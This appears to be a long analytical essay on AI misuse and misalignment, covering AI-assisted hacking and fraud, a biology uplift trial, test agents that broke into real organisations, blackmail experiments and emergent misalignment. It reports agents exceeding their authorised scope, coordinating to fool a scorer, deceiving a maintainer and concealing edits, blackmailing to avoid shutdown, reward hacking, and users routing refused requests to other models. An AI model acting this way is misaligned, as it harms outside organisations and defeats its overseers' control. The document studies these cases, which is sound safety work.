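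The attacker was still unidentified when Gambit published, so the motive is a guess. Accounts also differ on whether one person or a small group was responsible, which affects how much the AI contributed. Skilled teams could steal from several government agencies before language models existed. If one person did it in two and a half months, the AI did the work of most of a team.

### Break-ins with fewer people and less skill

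Anthropic has since published a much longer collection of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), this time with technical indicators for many of them. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

A group called GTG-10007, probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha, targeted roughly fifty organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates. The group set up AI agents that searched security products for unknown flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested it on laboratory copies and tried again until it worked. One of these loops found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Other agents scouted foreign government networks or collected documents on a schedule while the members were away. The group is confirmed to have stolen student data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems, and taken citizens' names,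 phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic classed the operation as espionage. At least one of the students already had some training, having interned at a security company, and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

The same collection includes people with very different aims. The last column of the table below is a judgement, since nobody ran the same operations without AI for comparison.

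| Who | What they wanted | What the AI did | What they could probably have done without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies linked to the Russian state | Military and diplomatic secrets, mostly about Ukraine | Ran phishing campaigns and rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it | Much the same, more slowly |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion gang | Ransom money | Took login tokens for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours | Similar thefts, with more people |
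| A lone French-speaking activist | To expose people linked to a political movement | Helped break into at least 14 of 42 targets and build a searchable site of personal data | Perhaps a few of the break-ins |
| A weapons group in northern Yemen | Guided rockets and missiles | Wrote and tested guidance software; one field test apparently failed | The same work, if they could find the engineers |
| A consultant working for Mali's intelligence service | To monitor about 25 million SIM cards | Did most of the software engineering | The same system, with a hired team or a commercial supplier |

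AI seems to have helped the lone activist most and the spies, who had an experienced service behind them, least. Anthropic found the same pattern and concluded that an operation's sophistication no longer indicates who is behind it. It also warned against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. The methods were mostly familiar, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting outdated software.

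A case from June 2026 is an even stronger candidate for uplift. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported that a beginner had breached 14 companies with the help of Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. He left serious flaws in his own work, and without AI he would probably have breached few of these companies or none.

More cases have followed since October. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers the security firm TrendAI's analysis of three hacking campaigns, one aimed at Japan. In November the FBI warned that criminals had been using ARTEX since at least August. ARTEX is a free tool that directs a language model through the stages of a break-in. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the FBI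 thinks the tool lets people with very little technical knowledge attack many organisations at once. In December the New York Times, citing US officials, reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using ARTEX against several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) notes that the US cybersecurity agency declined to comment and that Beijing denies such allegations, so the attribution is still unconfirmed.

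Within a few months, Google's threat researchers changed their assessment of how autonomous AI-driven attacks are. In September they described a thief who collected thousands of logins in under six hours with one written prompt and a set of prepared instructions. They had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack pipeline on real targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention*. By November, ETV Bharat reported, they had at least one case in which AI turned a newly released software patch into a working attack with no human involvement. A patch reveals the flaw it repairs, so an attacker who reads it quickly can target people who have not yet installed it. The tools still leave traces that defenders can spot.

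### Dangerous biology

An engineered epidemic could do far more harm than a stolen database. In its September 2026 collection, Anthropic described five cases of biological research that worried it. A platform in a region where Anthropic offers no service gave dozens of life scientists, some linked to military institutions, covert access to Claude. When Claude refused a request, the platform passed it to a more permissive model from another company. Another researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher used older, weaker ones, and Anthropic judged that their help was mainly clerical. Someone else used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The other two cases concerned venoms and toxins. The classifiers let most of that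 work through because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons.

These cases are doubtful examples of misuse. The users evaded Anthropic's rules on where it offers its service, but misuse here also requires an intention to cause harm. Anthropic wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". Research on how a virus becomes more dangerous can help people make a vaccine or a weapon. The users were working scientists, apparently with laboratories and funding, who could have done most of the work without Claude. When Anthropic searched thirty days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

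The older worry is that a chatbot could teach an untrained person to make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomised trial, which measures uplift directly because participants are given the AI at random. The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in an equipped laboratory on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a kind that researchers use to carry genes into cells. One group of 76 had only the internet, while the other 77 people also had the leading models of the day, with the safety classifiers switched off.

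Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain the difference, but with so few successes, the trial could also have missed a large effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, double the other group's rate, the difference would not have met the usual threshold for statistical significance.

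Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the evidence from all the tasks in an analysis they devised afterwards. It suggests AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could modestly reduce that chance or more than double it. The AI group got further through most of the steps, and its members who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. The models were much less helpful with DNA assembly, where they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

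The trial is the best public evidence on this question, and its results are reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models. It provides little evidence about the far stronger models of late 2026, or about trained scientists, who are involved in most of Anthropic's cases. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer give the same assurance about its current models. However, a real attacker would face difficulties that the trial's participants did not, starting with finding a laboratory.

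### Fraud, fakes and propaganda

In April 2026 a Chinese app studio was running more than 20 dating apps on which about three quarters of the profiles were AI characters. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged users to keep chatting. Anthropic found that in two weeks, more than 4,700 characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio hired real people for tasks Claude could not do, such as live video calls. In some exchanges where a user mentioned a serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but still replied in character.

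The studio wanted money, and swindlers have long made money by feigning romance. AI let the studio produce the conversations cheaply. A person typing one message a minute for eight hours a day would send 480, so the studio would have needed about 350 full-time writers to match the AI's output. Without AI, it might still have run the fraud, but on a much smaller scale.

Mass production doesn't guarantee an audience, though. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew hardly any readers. Propaganda spread furthest when the people behind it already had a broadcaster. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic put Claude's scripts on a local radio station every day. Claude probably helped only a little there, since someone who owned a radio station could already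 get scripts written without much difficulty.

Voice-cloning fraud and sexual deepfakes mostly involve tools that generate sound and images, so a company whose models write text sees little of them. In a typical voice fraud, the caller uses a short recording to clone the voice of a relative or manager, then asks for money. Fraudsters posed as grandchildren in trouble on the phone long before AI, and cloning adds a voice that the victim recognises. With sexual deepfakes, AI does nearly all the work of making the image. Someone who wanted to humiliate a classmate used to need skill with image-editing software, but now needs only a photograph and an app. The harm is also harder to reverse, since a bank can sometimes stop a payment but nobody can reliably recall a picture that has spread.

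Police learn of both offences mainly from victims. Some victims are too ashamed to report them, and victims of telephone fraud can rarely prove that the voice was synthetic. Totals based on complaints can therefore be too high or too low, although those for sexual images are almost certainly too low.

### What the record misses

The public record includes only the misuse that someone noticed and chose to publish. Each developer sees only its own customers, and Anthropic said it chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones. A developer that searches hard and publishes what it finds may seem to have the most dangerous model. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer has a log of what they do. The surveillance system in Mali runs on such local models, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account did not affect the finished system.

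Careless attackers are also over-represented among known cases. Gambit found the Mexican breach because the attacker's conversations were public. A careful spy who used AI well might leave no evidence. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and attributes this to stricter safeguards. It could also be partly because people who got past the safeguards escaped detection.

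Other biases exaggerate the problem. Security firms sell protection against the attacks they describe, and an attack can end up in a list of AI incidents even if the attacker only used a chatbot to tidy up some code. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, grades its evidence to help allow for this. By 17 November 2026 it held 289 reported attacks since the start of 2023, with AI use confirmed in 146. For 201 of the 289, it listed only one independent publisher. The yearly count rose from 27 in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. Some of that growth must come from more people looking for such attacks. But the share of cases in which AI carried out part of the attack itself also rose, from none in 2024 to 16 per cent in 2025 and 45 per cent in 2026. Greater attention alone would not obviously produce this shift, although autonomous attacks are more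 newsworthy.

Counting incidents is a poor way to measure harm that is rare and enormous. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that someone uses AI to start an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected toll would be 20,000 deaths a year, yet the chance of no such epidemic in the four years from 2023 to 2026 would be about 92 per cent (0.98 to the power of 4). Four years without one would therefore be little evidence against a risk of that size. For biology, a trial like that of Hong and colleagues is more informative than a long list of incidents, and somebody needs to repeat it with current models.

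## What harmful things have AI systems done without being asked?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents in their tests had attacked outsiders' computer systems without being asked to. The cases are unusually well documented because the testers kept logs, which include the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem before acting. The chain of thought is an imperfect guide to what happens inside the model, but it is the main evidence on whether an agent knew it was going too far.

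The facts that matter in each incident are the agent's instructions, what it did beyond them, which protections were missing or switched off, and the cause the investigators named.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it offers to the public, and an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, the agent has to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, the agent could use only the specified weakness, and any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access.

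Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. An agent stuck on one of them found it could leave messages for other agents in a shared store of software packages. Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the store in about five days, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents had obtained some of Hugging Face's internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories by 13 July.

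The agents attacked Hugging Face because of a false belief about the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, and concluded from it that a scorer would read their logs and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have earned a perfect score by handing in the flags they had calculated.

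Wijk and colleagues used a language model to sort the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and about 60 as motivated mainly by understanding the scorer. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, since the categories overlap and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the sorting in detail. The difference still matters to anyone who relies on such tests, because an agent that has learned to fool the scorer can cheat on every task, not only on one whose answer it has stolen.

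The agents' chains of thought show that many of them knew the attack was out of bounds. One agent noted that its user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack fell outside its task, then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Early press coverage suggested otherwise, with Fortune (2026) reporting in July that the agents might not even have considered the attack cheating. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The employee was probably right that the agents had no wish to do damage.

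A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the board, but none did.

The attack also gives some support to the theory that power is useful for almost any goal. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a broad interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure, often without a clear idea of how these would help. The agents' attitude to their own survival fits the theory less well. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash them or ruin their chance of passing, so that other agents could learn how to cheat, though some of these volunteers thought they had already failed and so had little to lose.

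OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It also ran the agents without the standing instructions and the automatic reviewer that it uses in its products. The agents all had access to the same software store, and flaws in it gave them a route to the internet.

OpenAI also had warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. Agents in training began leaving notes for one another in May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this later that month. On 27 June an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over the store. It fixed the flaw, started a fresh copy of the store and resumed the tests on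 7 July. It did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

OpenAI named three causes: impossible tasks, the models' persistence, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments. Its figures support the first two. The 198 tasks that no model has ever solved made up 22 per cent of the 898 tasks, but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to end up on the board.

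OpenAI described the incident as an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of events, but its own findings about training make that hard to accept as a full explanation. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it, and received the reward, which is an example of specification gaming. OpenAI's review found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model, and that attempts to probe forbidden systems increased during at least one of them. The rare combination of events may explain why the attack happened in July, but the tendency behind it had been growing for some time.

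Only a small share of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack, since it had launched tens of thousands and only 1,200 were on the board. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

The independent investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the research model themselves, and worked within a scope that OpenAI had set. There was so much text that they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they worried that it described the other agents too charitably. The finding that agents knew they were out of bounds is fairly reliable, because it rests on passages that people could read for themselves, but the percentages for motives are much less reliable.

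### Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, and three organisations were affected (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The tests used environments from Irregular, a company that helps AI developers evaluate their models.

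Anthropic told Claude to break into a machine in a fictional network and retrieve a flag. The prompt described everything as a simulation with no internet access, but it set no limits on where Claude could look. The test machines were actually connected to the internet, which neither company knew.

In four runs, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, so it attacked the real one and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but this never made it stop.

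Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The code stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the code would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, the correct year.

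During an exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped later in the run, after determining that the company was real and unrelated to the exercise.

The main missing protection was isolation, which was supposed to be in place according to the prompt. Anthropic had also switched off the classifiers and monitoring it uses on its public models, and nobody was watching the logs during the tests. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

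Anthropic traced the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. It judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and stressed that no model had pursued a goal of its own. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also published evidence against the conclusion, including the behaviour of Opus 4.7. The figure of six runs in 141,006 is a poor measure of how readily Claude attacks real targets, because Anthropic did not report how many of the 141,006 runs had an open connection.

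### The UK institute's 122 runs

Unlike in the other tests, AISI had deliberately left the internet on so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. The agents had to break into a simulated network and find a flag. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems that were off limits. It did not specify what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

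AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of these runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't fully independent. One agent left behind public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and used, so one agent's behaviour could set off another's.

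In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm in the outside world.

AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and had no live monitoring designed for the test. Its general security system raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when it detected data leaving through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

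AISI's account of the causes overlaps with OpenAI's. The agents were persistent and the task was hard, and in some runs the prompt wrongly suggested that there was no permitted solution. AISI also blamed the open internet access and the lack of an explicit ban on deceiving people. But it noted that some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so impossible tasks can't explain all of the behaviour.

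These incidents seem unlikely to have been a publicity stunt to show off the power of the new models, although the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators suspected this. AISI is a government body with no models to sell, and Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI had linked the attack to its own agents. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies.

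### Controlled experiments

Incidents show that a behaviour is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it occurs. To estimate its frequency, researchers simulate the same situation many times.

Outside testers ran simulations with GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI described the results in the model's safety report, or system card. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks, created fake identities, and sometimes asked for permission and then continued without human approval. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install.

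OpenAI, by contrast, describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. In tests of web browsing and professional computer work, OpenAI found it significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions. Both results could be correct, because a model might behave better in office work and worse in a difficult hacking task. When comparing models, the number of attacks attempted is a better measure of willingness than the number completed, which also depends on skill. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 30 per cent of runs, but one nearly always succeeds and the other succeeds one time in five. The first will complete about five times as many attacks, even though the two are equally willing.

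An older experiment put a model's goal in direct conflict with its employer's plans. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere had 16 models from several developers manage email at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model's instructions gave it the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The model then read emails showing that the company was changing direction and would shut the model down that afternoon, and that the executive behind the shutdown was having an affair.

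The researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model and counted how often each model threatened to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. No model resorted to blackmail in control runs without a goal conflict or a threat of replacement. Instructions not to use personal information as leverage reduced the blackmail considerably but did not eliminate it.

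Critics object that the scenario was contrived. They say the emails placed the secret beside the threat and left the model few other ways to protect its goal, and that a model trained on vast numbers of stories might just have continued the plot. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the situation was artificial and the options limited. They also found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with a story. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers didn't assign those beliefs at random, and whatever led the model to treat the scenario as real may also have made blackmail more likely.

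The high percentages therefore measure how these models, now old, behaved when a researcher had closed off the better options, not how often real work puts a model in that position. The 2026 incidents are slightly better evidence on that question, since OpenAI never intended its agents' tasks to be impossible and no one designed the tests to provoke attacks on outsiders. But those agents were under pressure because they couldn't complete their tasks, so the incidents aren't evidence that a model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced.

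### Which cases were mistakes?

An agent is misaligned if it goes past a limit it understands, even if it is only pursuing a good score, but an agent that attacks a real company because it believes the company is part of an exercise has made a mistake. This definition of misalignment is broader than the one Anthropic seems to have had in mind when it emphasised that its models had no goals of their own, because it also covers using means that the developer would reject.

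| Case | What the agent's reasoning suggests | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Many knew the attack was outside their task | Misalignment |
| Opus 4.7, two runs | It saw that the company was real but decided it must be part of the exercise | Undecided, closer to a mistake |
| Opus 4.7, the other two runs | It saw that the company was real and carried on | Undecided, closer to misalignment |
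| Mythos 5 on PyPI | It suspected that the internet was real, then talked itself out of it | Mistake, partly of its own making |
| Anthropic's research model | It took the targets for simulated ones and stopped when it learned otherwise | Mistake |
| AISI's 10 runs | The signs are mixed | Undecided |

The Opus 4.7 runs are hard to classify because Anthropic's account is not quite consistent. Anthropic says that in two of the four runs, the model explained away the real company as part of the exercise. Elsewhere it says that whenever a model recognised a real system, it kept going because it assumed this was part of the challenge. If the second statement is right, all four runs are closer to mistakes.

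The Mythos 5 case shows a weakness in sorting harms by what the system believed. Shah and colleagues ask whether the reason for a harm lay in the system or in its surroundings. Here the false belief began with the prompt, which was wrong about the internet. But to publish its code, Claude had to find an email provider and open a PyPI account, and it tried to raise money for a phone number. Most people would have realised by then that they were dealing with the real world. If training had taught the model to favour whatever conclusion let it continue, the reason would lie in the system, and the case would count as misalignment. A single run can't establish that the model has this habit. Anthropic wrote that the model's behaviour fell short of the ideal, whatever the model believed.

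The deception in AISI's tests may be weaker evidence of misalignment than it first appears. An agent that edits its earlier activity to look harmless evidently expects someone to object, but an agent that believed the maintainer was a character in the simulation might have done the same. AISI has said that it can't yet be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. Its prompt also left room for doubt, because it listed some forbidden systems but gave no rules for the internet as a whole.

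The same question applies to the incidents with Meta and Google models in tests run by Irregular, and to the June incident involving a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. To classify them, an investigator would need to know what the agents' instructions permitted and what the agents believed about their targets, because reaching a system they should not have touched is compatible with either classification.

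Most of these cases arose in tests of models without the safeguards that the public versions have. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised forbidden infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions used in OpenAI's products. That is reassuring for customers, although OpenAI was testing its own products.

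This behaviour also occurs outside hacking tests, in tasks that give the agent nothing to attack. On 8 May, during training, an OpenAI agent was working on a spreadsheet that referred to files the agent could not open, so it tried to break through the software store to the internet. Five days later, another agent needed a missing file from a protein database and used a stranger's exposed login token to search for it on Hugging Face.

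## Can use and goals be told apart when AI acts on its own?

A company whose network is under attack can't easily tell whether a spy sent the AI agent or the agent started hacking on its own to pass a test. The logs show stolen passwords and copied files in both cases. Some researchers conclude that the distinction between misuse and misalignment is no longer worth making. Others would keep it but disagree about what it should separate.

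### One process with two beginnings

*Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024), a talk based on Ngo's research at OpenAI, proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. A person who misuses a tool carries out the harmful act, whereas misusing an agent mostly means giving it an instruction, which it then plans and carries out by itself. Ngo argued that, apart from the initial instruction, this looks much the same as an agent doing the same thing unprompted.

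He also pointed out that engineers do much of the same work against both dangers. Software that monitors what users ask of a model overlaps with software that monitors what the model does. Another example is the search for backdoors, which are hidden reactions planted in a model and triggered by a particular input. Finding one is much like finding a system that behaves well until it detects an opportunity to misbehave, because in both cases the behaviour changes sharply on inputs that the testers don't know.

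Ngo thinks that, for governments, who is involved matters more. People usually discuss biological weapons as something terrorists might build with an open-weight model, which is a reason to keep weights secret. But states have probably built most of the worst ones, and a state will have its own models even if nobody publishes theirs. Someone who worries mainly about states might therefore want more open models to help the defenders. Likewise, a misaligned system on one obscure server is a different problem from the same system running throughout an army.

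Ngo instead proposes the concept of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems that tries to take power illegitimately. He argues that those working against such a group usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge.

That is right for people defending a network, but not for those who have to stop the next attack at its source. A developer that finds a spy among its customers can close the spy's account. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had no account to close, so it had to examine its own training and tests. Ngo's definition also covers only attempts to take power, so it excludes the hospital agent that deleted records to lower an error count.

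### Who wanted the outcome?

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk), attacked an older version of the distinction. He argued that the word "accident" suggests nobody could have foreseen the harm, which excuses developers who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests that someone intended the harm, although hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. Krueger expects something in between, in which fairly selfish people, under pressure from competition, accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal gain. He therefore regards most existential risk from AI as structural, like climate change.

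The replies under his post show that much of this dispute is about words. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind research plan, observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" was the word that sounded as if no particular person or firm had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

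Steven Byrnes, another commenter, offered a simpler test: if an AGI kills everyone, did the people who turned it on want that to happen? He thought this question was needed because newcomers tend to assume that warnings about AI are about villains, however often he tells them otherwise. Rob Bensinger restated the test in terms of what the developers intended and applied it to the hard case of a would-be dictator who builds a powerful system and then loses control of it. He counted this as an accident because the dictator's wishes made no difference to the result.

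Krueger asked whether "intended" meant that the developers sought the outcome or only that they could have predicted it. In his view, a known side effect is not an accident. Byrnes gave an example that fits neither label, in which two countries each order their AI systems to win a war and everyone dies in the crossfire. The systems followed orders, but neither side wanted the result. Byrnes agreed that "accident or misuse" is a bad way to divide the risk of extinction, but he still thought it useful to ask whether a system had done something its designers did not want.

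I think Byrnes and Krueger are both right, because they are answering different questions. An engineer needs to know whether the system departed from what people wanted, and a court needs to know who was careless. Calling a system misaligned doesn't excuse a developer who was grossly negligent in releasing it.

### Loose orders, planted text and planted aims

Byrnes's test is harder to apply when the harm has several causes. Suppose the manager of a clinic tells an agent to get the waiting list below 200 names by Friday. The agent cancels the appointment of every patient who fails to answer an email within an hour, including some who are too ill to read email. The order was lawful, and nobody wanted the patients to lose their treatment. This is misalignment because the agent used means the manager would have rejected, though the vague order contributed. Requiring a person to approve every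 batch of cancellations would have prevented the harm.

But perhaps the manager guessed what the agent would do and preferred not to ask. He still didn't want the cancellations, so Byrnes's test would give the same result as before. A more revealing test is whether he would have stopped the agent if he had seen its plan. If not, the case comes close to misuse. An approval step helps here too, because it makes him look at the plan and leaves a record of what he knew.

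An outsider can also redirect an agent. For example, a shopkeeper asks an agent to compare suppliers' offers, and one of the documents contains an instruction for the agent to send the shop's customer files to a stranger. The agent receives both orders and documents as text, so it may treat this instruction as an order from the shopkeeper. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The shopkeeper and the developer are honest, and only the outsider intends harm. Under Byrnes's test, the loss would count as an accident because the people who switched the agent on didn't want it, even though the outsider planned it. The test works better if it covers everyone who deliberately influenced the system.

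The most dependable remedy is probably to require the user's approval before an agent that reads strangers' documents can send files out. Developers can also train models to ignore orders they find in documents, but an attacker can keep trying new wordings. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that agents are currently particularly vulnerable. Something similar can happen without a malicious person, as the messages among OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026.

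An outsider or a disloyal employee could also interfere much earlier by altering the training data, perhaps planting a backdoor that makes the model favour the tamperer. After training, the model itself has a goal in the sense used here. The goal came from a person's intention, but the model keeps it even if that person dies or changes their mind. The developer's best protection is to limit who can change the data, record every change, and keep a trusted copy for comparison.

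A planted aim and one that arose by chance may look identical in use, as Ngo's argument implies. They need different repairs, though. If investigators find the training examples that were altered to plant the aim, the developer can remove them and retrain the model. When the model learned the wrong aim from unaltered data, there are no such examples to remove, and retraining on the same data may well produce the same fault.

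### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also give a model bad tendencies that nobody intended. Developers often adapt a finished model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small set of examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws the requests had not asked for. After about 6,000 such examples, a model will praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

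*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two comparisons by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned some models on secure code and others on flawed code that the user had requested for an educational purpose, and neither group showed the same broad effect. The educational version is more informative because the code was just as flawed and only its apparent purpose had changed. The model that did show the effect seems to have learned something closer to "harm the person you are helping" than to "write bad code".

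Misaligned answers were less common than the most alarming examples suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found them 20 per cent of the time on eight questions, but the researchers had picked those questions afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained one version of each model on flawed code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete 240 neutrally worded sentences. One sentence began with the speaker being betrayed by someone they had trusted. A model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while its counterpart described hunting the person down with a gun. Another language model scored the answers, and the researchers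 counted a case only if the version trained on flawed code did significantly worse than the one trained on secure code.

GPT-4o showed the effect again. The researchers ran the whole procedure twice on each of the 12 open models, with different random settings. Only two models showed the effect both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it once, and seven never did. The effect tended to appear late in training. In one run, the largest model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any measurable misbehaviour. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early would have avoided the effect while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task.

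Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining. That seems too optimistic as a general claim. They gave hostile prompts to an early copy of one large model, saved before the effect appeared, and it behaved much like the fully trained version, so stopping early had not made it safe. Flawed code may also be a weak trigger for misalignment. They cite earlier work by Chua and colleagues in which a model with 32 billion weights gave no misaligned answers after training on flawed code, but gave them about 42 per cent of the time after training on bad medical advice.

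Later studies have produced the effect in many other ways. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists replications with medical advice, with models that reason before answering, and with "reward hacks", another name for specification gaming. Reward hacks are the most worrying trigger in practice because they can slip into ordinary training, as they did at OpenAI. Minder and colleagues, cited in the same paper, object that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and they recommend mixing in harmless data.

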